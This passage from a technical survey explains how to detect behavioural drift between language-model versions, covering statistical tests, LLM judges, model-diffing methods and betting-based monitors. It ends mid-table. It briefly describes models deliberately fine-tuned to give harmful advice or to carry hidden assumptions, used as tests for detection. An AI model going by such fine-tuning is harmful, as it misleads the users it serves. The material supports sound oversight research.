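The second approach measures a trait chosen in advance. A fixed classifier gives each response a behavior score, such as the probability that it is toxic, that it refuses the request or that its tone is positive. The audit by Richter and colleagues uses toxicity scores. A language model judge can also assign the scores. The scorer has to stay the same, or a change in the scorer will look like a change in the model.

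Some useful scores, such as length, need no classifier. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day through its chat interface. On six days in September 2026, the model gave a different knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end). On those days its comments were 16% longer and its average score for proposed reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67, while its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but the difference in length supports the explanation that Anthropic was serving another model or configuration under the same name.

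Plain counts can also mislead, because many depend on length. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) compared 12 older models in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* and reported a unique-word ratio of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 60.6% for Llama 3 70B. But they capped GPT-4's responses at 250 tokens and Llama's at 512. Longer texts repeat more words, so the different caps may explain part of the gap. Modarres and colleagues reduce this problem by computing the ratio within windows of 10 or 50 words and averaging the results.

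### Comparing two sets of scores

The simplest comparison is the difference between the two average scores, which for a yes-or-no score is the difference between two shares. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 papers. With one prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The gap persisted when the prompt and client software changed, staying between 43 and 79 percentage points, while those changes moved each model's share by at most 25 points.

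An average can stay the same while the scores behind it change, so several other measures compare the whole distribution. The table applies four measures to invented toxicity scores, where every response scores 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9:

| | Score 0.1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 | Change in average | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein | Population stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 15% | 5% | – | – | – | – |
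| Update A | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Update B | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Update C | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap, over all possible cutoffs, between the shares of old and new responses that score at or below the cutoff. After update A, the share at or below 0.1 falls from 80% to 70%, so the statistic is 0.10.

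The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which the old scores would have to move to match the new ones. Update A moves the scores of 10% of the responses by 0.4, and update B moves the scores of 5% by 0.8, so the distance is 0.04 for both.

The population stability index (PSI) sorts scores into bins and adds up (q − p) × ln(q/p) across the bins, where p is a bin's old share of the scores and q is its new share. For update C, the three terms are 0.003, 0.110 and 0.035, which add up to 0.15. The index is infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the two samples, so software usually adds a small amount to empty bins.

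Updates B and C both double the share of highly toxic responses, which is probably what a developer would worry about most, but their KS statistic is half that of update A. With 1,000 responses from each version, the usual threshold for significance is about 0.06, so the KS test would flag only update A. If severe cases matter most, it is better to count them directly. Comparing the shares of responses that score 0.9 would easily detect updates B and C, since a rise from 5% to 10% is more than four standard errors.

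PSI is very noisy in small samples. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) asked three models five questions about gifts, ten times each within 36 minutes, and compared the brand counts in the first five answers with those in the last five. The median PSI was 0.63, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. But the KS test flagged none of the 15 combinations of model and question, and Żatuchin concludes that PSI is unreliable with so few answers.

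That conclusion is right, but the KS result adds little support for it. With five answers on each side, the lowest p-value the KS test can give is 2/252, or 0.008. After correcting for 15 tests, Żatuchin required a p-value below 0.0033, so the KS test could not have reached significance however large the change was.

Even when a model hasn't changed, its average population stability index (PSI) is roughly 2(k − 1)/n, with k bins and n responses on each side of the comparison. Three bins and five responses give 0.8. Żatuchin recommends at least 20 responses on each side, but with ten bins the formula still gives 0.9, so PSI needs either far more responses or fewer bins. On a larger dataset with 50 responses on each side, PSI flagged only one of 180 combinations that used politically neutral questions.

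### How fixed scorers go wrong

A fixed classifier measures only the trait it was built for. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several biases in how a Claude model answered moral questions. When the researchers repeated the measurements under the same model name, one bias had halved and another was exactly the same. Someone who tracked only the second would have missed the change. The model had also begun to refuse two questions about veterinary care, a change that neither bias score was designed to capture.

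Classifiers can also make the opposite error and mistake a new style for a new trait. Ko and colleagues also developed a more robust method, which was right 99.7% of the time on new texts from the versions it was trained on. On later versions of the same families, it attributed 15.7% of the texts to the wrong family, although no company had replaced its model with a rival's. Those texts apparently looked more like another family's examples than like the older ones from their own, and the method had to choose one of the families it was trained on.

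Simple rules make similar mistakes. One of the datasets Żatuchin reanalyzed counted mentions of companies, including the accounting firm EY, by searching for their names in lowercase text. The search found EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, because words such as "they" and "money" contain those letters. A corrected search found it in 437. With the faulty search, an update that made answers longer could have seemed to make the model recommend EY more often.

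Classifier errors can create the appearance of drift if the error rates change between model versions. Suppose a refusal classifier catches 90% of real refusals and wrongly flags 2% of other responses. If the model refuses 5% of requests, the measured rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4%. As long as both error rates stay constant, the measured change is 88% of the true one, so drift looks only slightly smaller than it is. But suppose an update makes the model open many helpful answers with "I can't be certain, but," and the classifier now wrongly flags 8% of all non-refusals. The measured rate rises to 12.1%, nearly double, even though the model still refuses 5% of requests.

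The classifier's published accuracy doesn't reflect this problem, because its developers measured that accuracy on older text. Reading a sample of flagged responses from each version would reveal it. In this example, about 70% of the flagged responses are real refusals before the update, but only 37% afterward.

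## How well can a language model judge what has changed?

A language model judge needs only a written description of a trait to score responses for it, whereas a fixed classifier scores only the trait its developers built it for. A company that starts to worry about flattery can therefore score a year of stored responses for it within a day. A judge can also compare two responses directly, or read a batch from each version of the model and describe how they differ. But the judge is a language model too, so it makes mistakes, and its provider may update it.

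### Grading, comparing and describing

In the simplest design, the judge grades one response at a time against a rubric that describes what each grade means. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had Gemini models grade assistant responses this way for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The drift score is the difference between the average grades of old and new responses. This takes little compute because the judge grades each response only once and the grade can be reused. But old grades are comparable with new ones only if the judge stays the same.

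In a blind comparison, the judge receives a prompt with an old and a new response, without labels showing which is which, and picks the more cautious one, for example. If nothing has changed, the new response should win about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. Using the same prompt and judge for both responses removes two sources of noise. But the win rate doesn't measure the size of a change. A model that became slightly more cautious on every prompt would win every comparison, as would one that became extremely cautious.

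In both designs, someone has to choose the trait in advance. The alternative is to ask a language model how the outputs differ. When Sun and colleagues did this for their chatbots, the model described ChatGPT's explanations as detailed and in-depth, and Claude's as more concise and direct. Such a description is only a hypothesis, because a model asked for differences will usually supply some, even if both batches of outputs came from the same source.

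### VibeCheck

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, automated both the search for differences and the testing. They call a difference a "vibe" and define it as an axis with a description of each end, such as formal to friendly. The system works in three stages:

1. **Discovery.** GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' responses, five prompts at a time, and proposes axes on which the responses differ. A summary step keeps the axes that come up most often.
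2. **Validation.** Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, compare further pairs of responses on each axis. A pair scores 1 if model A is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if there is no clear difference or the axis doesn't apply.
3. **Iteration.** A simple classifier uses these scores to predict which model wrote which response. GPT-4o then examines the pairs that the classifier got wrong and looks for axes missing from the list. Dunlap and colleagues normally ran three rounds.

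An axis stays on the list only if it passes two tests. First, the two judges must agree more than chance would predict, which Dunlap and colleagues measure with Cohen's kappa. The minimum kappa is 0.2. Two judges who would agree on 50% of pairs by chance reach that minimum if they actually agree on 60%, because (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Second, the average score must be at least 0.05 from zero, so that one model is consistently higher.

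Both thresholds are lenient. If both sets of responses came from one unchanged model and 60% of 200 pairs scored 0, the average score would still be more than 0.05 from zero about a quarter of the time. The classifier's accuracy on pairs not used in the search is better evidence.

The main experiment compared Llama 3 70B with either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the responses of two anonymous models. With ten axes from the search, the classifier identified the model 80% of the time, compared with 69% after a single round and 72% with ten common axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance. Llama's responses had more jokes, bold text and examples, and fewer comments on ethics. The ten axes from the search also predicted which response people preferred 61% of the time, but GPT-4o's list did equally well, so the search helped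 to tell the models apart but not to find the differences that users care about.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with human readers. In an earlier study, 200 people had compared GPT-3.5's answers with human answers and come up with ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them, but it missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question. The first is arguably the most important of the ten. A false statement can look exactly like a true one, so a judge that doesn't know the facts may be unable to tell them apart.

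Another weakness is that repeated runs can produce different lists of axes. Anyone using such a system to monitor drift should keep the axes from the first run and score them again each time, because a new list could be mistaken for a change in the outputs.

### Why a named difference needs fresh responses

A model that reads 20 pairs of responses and reports the most striking difference has in effect searched a very large number of candidate traits. Suppose the old and new versions are identical and there are 100 candidate traits. In each pair, it is a coin toss which version shows more of a given trait. There is only a 2% chance that the new version will show more of a given trait in 15 or more of the 20 pairs. But if the traits are independent, there is an 88% chance that this will happen for at least one of the 100. On 20 fresh pairs, the new version would show more of that trait only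 about ten times.

Fresh data solves this problem for one hypothesis, but testing many brings it back in a milder form, because about one in 20 false hypotheses will pass at the 0.05 level. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of m hypotheses from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m. The hypotheses up to that position pass. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The fourth fails, although it would pass if tested alone. On average, at most about 5% of the hypotheses that pass will be false.

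In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) sort the prompts into groups by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes one hypothesis. A second model then reads the hypothesis and a response to a new prompt, without being told which version wrote the response, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the hypothesis's description of each version. The hypothesis passes if the ratings separate the two versions well enough.

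In a test of the method, a Gemini model was given one of 36 personas through a hidden instruction and compared with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the persona, even though the prompts were about other personas. Nearly all of the hypotheses reliably separated the two versions, but only about 65% of the prompt groups produced one that named the right persona. The other groups mostly produced hypotheses about related but vaguer traits. A hypothesis can therefore separate two versions reliably without being the best description of what changed.

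They then examined three real changes to open-weight models. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135 tested) | Text openings to complete (50 tested) | Questions about misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reasoning model's outputs | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37 | 13 |
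| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had found almost no change in the edited model. In longer responses, though, the model often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, which would not have been apparent from the first word of each response. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.

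The results for the Harry Potter model depended heavily on the prompts. Personality statements revealed no change, but when the model had to complete texts, it left blanks or made factual errors more often than the baseline. The effect was weak, with an average AUC of 0.59 for the hypotheses that passed, where 0.5 is chance. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents, so trying several kinds of prompt is affordable.

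### Comparing responses through sparse autoencoders

Another way to search for differences is to count concepts from a fixed dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a token, into a more readable form. It turns the activations x into a much longer list a, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from that list:

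a = σ(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training penalizes poor reconstructions and lists with many nonzero entries, so each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fed other models' responses to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of 65,536 features became active. For each feature, they subtracted the share of one model's responses that activated it from the share of the other's. A language model relabeled the 200 features with the largest differences and summarized them in at most ten hypotheses, which a judge checked. The method needs only the text of the responses, so it also works on models behind closed endpoints.

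They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. For example, when a riddle described a carton of eggs and then asked about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket. Across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, each generation discussed trade-offs more often than the last, and the models began to offer personalized follow-ups from GPT-4.1 on. Generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as using their method, partly because their method computes a response's features only once. A monitor that repeatedly compares outputs with the same baseline could therefore reuse the baseline's features.

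Jiang and colleagues also reported that their method found larger differences than language models did. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with an improved language model method and found that neither method was clearly better. They generated hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts and tested them on 500 others, recording how often each hypothesis applied (its frequency) and how often it pointed to the right model when it did (its accuracy).

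Accuracy and frequency are worth keeping separate. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. A trait that applied to every prompt and pointed to the right model 51.7% of the time would produce the same net difference, but few people would consider the two traits equally important.

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. Both methods detected that the preview used more tables, and a direct count confirmed it. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's responses, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's. The language model method described the change as organizing information in tables, and the autoencoder method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters. The first description is more useful to most readers,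 but the second is easier to check with a simple program.

Feature labels can also mislead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many features that seem to represent reasoning respond to words and phrases that often accompany it. If a "reasoning" feature becomes more common after an update, the model may only be using those phrases more often.

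Neither method found a hidden change in a third model, which developers had fine-tuned to assume that the user was a woman. Few of the prompts could reveal this assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those. Access to the model's internals might have helped. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internals of two models using a single dictionary of features for both, but presents its findings as leads that still need rigorous validation.

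### How judges go wrong

All of these methods rely on a judge at some point, and the order of two responses can affect a judge's verdict. Dunlap and colleagues therefore have each judge compare every pair twice, with the order swapped, and score the pair 0 if the verdict changes. This removes the bias but reduces statistical power, because close comparisons become ties.

Judges may also prefer text like their own. Dunlap and colleagues mention this bias, and it could have affected one of their own results. They investigated why GPT-4o's solutions to mathematics problems won 76% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 405B's when both had the right answer, but the judges were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not people. GPT-4o's solutions were more concise, which may be a good reason to prefer them, but the experiment can't separate that from a judge's bias toward its own style. When measuring drift, it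 is safer to use a judge from a different family than the model under test.

A preference for long responses would be just as troublesome, because updates to a model often change the length of its responses. Judges also disagree about length itself. When Li had two Gemini judges grade the same assistant responses, their grades correlated at 0.88 for helpfulness but only 0.46 for verbosity.

Irrelevant text can sway a judge if it sounds authoritative. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had models grade research proposals, sometimes with a list of defects from a different proposal attached. The list lowered an older Qwen judge's grades for sound proposals by 0.95 points and its successor's by 0.30. An update that makes a model criticize its own answers might similarly lower the grades a judge gives them.

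The most basic problem is that a language model judge can disagree with people. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a benchmark on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%. Agreement between two judges is only weak evidence that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. The only direct check is to have people label a sample of the responses.

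### When the judge changes

A judge that always makes the same mistakes can still be useful for measuring change. A particular danger when measuring drift is that an update to the judge changes the score even though the model being measured has stayed the same.

Zhang and Yang measured how large this effect can be. They had successive versions of three open-weight judges grade the same proposals, so any difference had to come from the judge. The table shows the change in the average grade, in standard deviations, and the percentage of the top 30% of proposals that changed between versions. It also shows how many percentage points higher that was than the change between two runs of the same version.

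| Judge update | Average grade | Change in the top 30% | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (possibly chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 points |

Two of these three judges became more lenient in their newer versions, although many people assume that newer judges are stricter. The most serious failure, which the average doesn't show, was that the new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same grade. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so the fault was in turning an assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of grades, and the problem didn't appear when the same judge graded computer code.

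Subtracting the average shift from the new grades wouldn't have corrected the Gemma judge's grades either. It graded weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than its predecessor did, and strong ones 0.43 higher. For both Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line conversion from old grades to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation between proposals in how far their grades moved.

The remedy is to keep the baseline's responses, not only their grades, and to have one frozen judge grade old and new responses together. With an open-weight judge, a team can store the weights and keep using the same serving software. With a closed judge, it can only request a dated snapshot, which the provider will eventually retire. The replacement then has to rescore the stored responses. Let S(J, R) be the average grade that judge J gives to responses R, with 1 for the old judge or responses and 2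 for the new. The total change splits into two parts:

S(J₂, R₂) − S(J₁, R₁) = [S(J₂, R₁) − S(J₁, R₁)] + [S(J₂, R₂) − S(J₂, R₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new judge on the old responses, and the second is the model's drift, measured by the new judge. Suppose the average grade on a dashboard rises from 7.0 in March to 7.6 in June, but the June judge gives the March responses an average of 7.5. Then 0.5 of the rise comes from the judge and 0.1 from the model. This split works only if the new judge's grades still distinguish between responses. With the new Mistral judge, the second bracket would be near zero almost regardless of how the model changed.

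Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls before relying on it. They advise against using it if more than half of its grades are the same. If its ranking of responses differs from the old judge's by more than rankings vary between repeated runs, they advise rescoring everything or keeping the old judge. Adjusting the scale is enough only if the ranking holds and the average has moved. They settled on these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the test still needs to be tried elsewhere. When they applied it to the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the result was to adjust the scale, because GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations. In a larger sample the shift was 0.73.

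Li's method watches for judge changes continuously. People grade 200 stored responses in advance, and the current judge regrades one of them after every five new responses. The stored responses never change, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades changes by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which grades slightly higher, the method detected the new judge in all 60 simulated runs with assistant responses and in 50 of 60 with summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but Li notes that this is partly because the main monitor reacts only to falling grades.

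A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse. The method still attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with assistant responses and in every run with summaries. These results depend on waiting for 300 more responses before attributing a change to the product, and on regrading stored responses often enough. In a test with an artificial drop in grades, Li used only 50 stored responses and regraded one for every 20 new ones. With those settings, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the product.

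*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people when the cases it scores change, for example because users start asking about new subjects. People therefore need to label fresh samples from time to time.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Human labels also make it possible to correct the rate that a judge reports. Suppose a judge looks for responses that give unsafe advice. It catches 90% of the true cases (its sensitivity, q₁) and clears 95% of the other responses (its specificity, q₀). If the true rate is θ, the judge will flag a share

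p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = 0.05 + 0.85θ

of all responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

An observed rate of 8% then implies a true rate of 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%, and an observed rate of 12% implies 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%.

| Per 1,000 responses | Before the update | After the update |
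|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 80 | 120 |
| True cases among those flagged | 32 | 74 |
| False alarms | 48 | 46 |
| Estimated true cases in total | 35 | 82 |

The raw rate rose by half, but the true rate more than doubled. False alarms made up most of the flags before the update and their number barely changed, so they made the relative increase look smaller. With this judge, the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below one third.

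The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one, because q₀ and q₁ come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of responses the judge scored, m₁ is the number of human-labeled true cases, and m₀ is the number of other labeled responses. With 1,000 scored responses and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error of the 3.5% estimate is 2.7 percentage points, which makes the estimate almost useless. Nearly all of that comes from the uncertainty in q₀. For a rare behavior, it is therefore best to spend most of the labeling budget on responses that don't show it. With 1,000 such labels, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

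The change between two versions is easier to estimate than either rate. If the error rates are the same for both versions, subtracting one estimate from the other cancels q₀ from the numerator, and the change is (12% − 8%)/0.85 = 4.7 points. Even with only 100 labels of each kind, its standard error is about 1.6 points.

The correction fails when the judge's error rates change with the model's style, as in the earlier refusal classifier example. If the judge clears only 91% of the harmless responses after the update, an observed rate of 12% implies a true rate of 0.03/0.81, or 3.7%. The model has hardly changed, but correcting with the old error rates made it look as if unsafe advice had more than doubled.

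Fiedler found an extreme case of this with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. The value of q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 when the verdicts carry no information, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, and correcting them with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Two versions of one model will usually be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but confirming that their error rates match requires labels from both versions.

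If the error rates differ, people have to label a sample from each version. A method called PPI++ starts from the rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to reduce the noise:

θ = (rate in the human labels) + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labeled ones)

The weight λ shrinks toward zero if the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the human labels, so a poor judge does limited harm. On the biology questions, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

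## When should a measured difference raise an alarm?

The tests described so far compare two sets of responses once. A monitor repeats the comparison every hour or every day, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test at the 5% level runs every hour for a day on independent samples from an unchanged model, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

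Real monitors often reuse data from one test to the next, so their tests aren't independent, but repeated testing still causes false alarms. Li simulated a common way of monitoring a judge. Every time a new grade arrives, a standard z-test at the 5% level checks whether the gap between the judge's recent grades and the human ones has changed. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed. In runs with a real change, 16 of 60 detections came before the change.

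One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. An hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year, so each would need a p-value below about 0.000006, and a permutation test needs about 175,000 shuffles to produce a value that small. The monitor would also still test each hour separately, so a small but lasting change might never be significant in any single hour, even if a month of data would leave no doubt about it.

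### Testing by betting

Testing by betting solves both problems. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed, at odds that give no expected gain if it hasn't. For example, a judge might compare old and new responses blind and pick the more cautious one each time. The bettor stakes 20% of current wealth on the new response in each comparison, so wealth is multiplied by 1.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss. If the model hasn't changed, wins and losses are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. If the new response wins 60% of the time, wealth typically grows by about 2% per comparison.

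The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If the wealth grows 2% per comparison, this takes about 150 comparisons. At 5% growth it takes 62, because 1.05⁶² is just over 20.

A result called Ville's inequality limits the false alarms. If Wₜ is the wealth after t steps and the model hasn't changed, then

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs and however often anyone looks. If many bettors played, each stopping at 20, and more than 5% of them got there, their average wealth would be above 1, which the rules of the game make impossible. Statisticians call this kind of wealth an e-value, and Leshin and colleagues use e-values to combine the evidence from successive fingerprints.

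The bettor can choose each bet by any rule that uses only past data. A bad choice doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it can greatly reduce power. If the new response wins only 52% of the time, a bettor who keeps staking 20% will gradually lose money even though the model has changed. With the best stake, 4%, reaching 20 takes about 3,700 comparisons.

A long period without change also delays the alarm. While the model stays the same, the bettor who stakes 20% loses about 2% of their wealth per comparison, and after 1,000 comparisons has about a billionth of the original amount. If the model then changes so that the new response wins 60% of the time, the alarm takes more than 1,100 further comparisons instead of 150. Lowering the stakes after poor results reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate the delay.

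*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by starting a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every step and adding up the wealth of all of them. One of them will have started just before the change, so it has no earlier losses to recover. However, the guarantee is weaker. With a threshold of 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps, so an hourly monitor with a threshold of 20 could raise a false alarm every 20 hours on average. Limiting false alarms to at most about one a year requires a threshold of 8,760. Because wealth grows exponentially, reaching 8,760 takes only about three times as long as reaching 20.

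Their method also uses a stored set of baseline data to estimate what an unchanged model would produce. This makes the guarantee approximate, but 30 stored examples were enough in their experiments. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, learned betting strategies detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms.

### Richter and colleagues' audit

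Richter and colleagues applied betting to the behavior of language models. Their test compares a baseline model with a current one as follows:

1. Both models respond to the same batch of prompts.
2. A fixed scorer gives each response a behavior score between 0 and 1. For toxicity they used Perspective API, whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic.
3. A small neural network φ converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. It has learned from earlier batches to give high numbers to scores typical of the baseline and low numbers to scores typical of the current model.
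4. For each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε, where b is the baseline's score and b′ is the current model's.
5. If the wealth reaches 20, the test raises an alarm. Otherwise the network also trains on this batch, and the process repeats.

If φ(b) is 0.3 and φ(b′) is 0.1, the wealth is multiplied by 1.2 and divided by e^ε. Dividing by e^ε on every bet builds in the tolerance ε. The test measures the distance between the two sets of scores as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain.

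With ε = 0, the test checks for any change. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two models of similar size, Mistral and Gemma, on unsafe responses, and saved ten versions of each during training. They compared each version with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts. Even for the versions closest to the original Llama, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further away.

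To measure false alarms, each original model was compared with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. In the same test on the ten altered versions of Llama, one version had a rate of 8% and the others 0%. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so 8% is two false alarms and is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

Their comparison with an ordinary test is weak evidence for the same reason. They repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts and got false alarm rates of 8.3% for Llama, 8.3% for Gemma and 0% for Mistral. Betting had a rate of 4.2% for Llama and 0% for the other two. The difference for Llama is two false alarms versus one. The main support for betting comes from Ville's inequality and results like Li's.

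### Setting the tolerance from known changes

A distance of 0.01 means little by itself, so Richter and colleagues measured the distances that familiar changes produce and used those as tolerances:

| Known change | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7 | Toxicity | 0.0038 |
| Llama 3 8B with and without examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) | Translation quality | 0.0072 |
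| Llama 3 70B with and without examples in the prompt | Translation quality | 0.0604 |
| Llama 3 8B and a version tuned to refuse less | Toxicity | 0.076 |

They then fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3 8B, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or translation, to see whether this would affect toxicity. Average toxicity rose. With the tolerance set at 0.0038, the test flagged all five versions every time. It flagged fewer as the tolerance rose toward 0.076.

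Surprisingly, the most toxic model was a version trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, rather than the one tuned to refuse less. A developer who had checked only that version's coding would have missed its toxicity. However, the comparison is not quite even because, going by the paper's training settings, the most toxic version was trained on about 16,400 examples and the less-refusing one on only about 1,600. The stereotype data may also have contained offensive text, and Richter and colleagues did not test the three tasks separately.

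In two settings where the tolerance was above the estimated distance, the test still raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time. (The paper's figure of 8.6% is the probability of exactly three.) The tolerance may also have been slightly too low, because the distance is hard to estimate. As the network trained on more data, its estimates for some altered models kept rising until the data ran out. A tolerance therefore has to be estimated from about as much data as the test will use.

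In the translation audits, the test's results depended heavily on the known change used to set the tolerance. For Llama 3 8B, few-shot prompting raised the average translation quality score only from 0.168 to 0.177. With that difference as the tolerance, the test nearly always detected a switch to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, within 100 prompts. For Llama 3 70B, few-shot prompting raised the score much more, from 0.079 to 0.121. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, and the test raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Aya's average score was 55% higher than Llama's without few-shot prompting, a difference many users would want to know about. The test applied its tolerance correctly, but few-shot prompting was a poor standard for a negligible change.

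Chauvin and colleagues used a simpler tolerance when they tracked log probabilities on live endpoints. They raised an alarm only if a score was both unusual for its endpoint and above 1.0, meaning that the probabilities of the top tokens had typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7. This threshold filters out trivial changes, but probably also many of the subtle ones that the method could detect in their controlled trials.

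### Significant differences and equivalent models

Without a tolerance, a large enough sample makes even trivial changes statistically significant, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes of its more than 11,000 paired trials. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' accuracy on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles and found significant differences for four models. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 percentage points, which was well within the 10-point margin the study had set for equivalence.

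Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a nonsignificant result may only reflect low power. Concluding that two models behave alike requires an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that they differ by at least some margin. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that any difference is smaller than the margin. Drug regulators have long used such tests to decide whether a cheaper drug works as well as an established one.

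The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. If the margin is 3 percentage points, one test asks whether the data rule out an increase of 3 points or more, and the other whether they rule out a decrease of 3 points or more. If both do so at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within that margin. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The table applies it to invented changes in a model's refusal rate:

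| Measured change (points) | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
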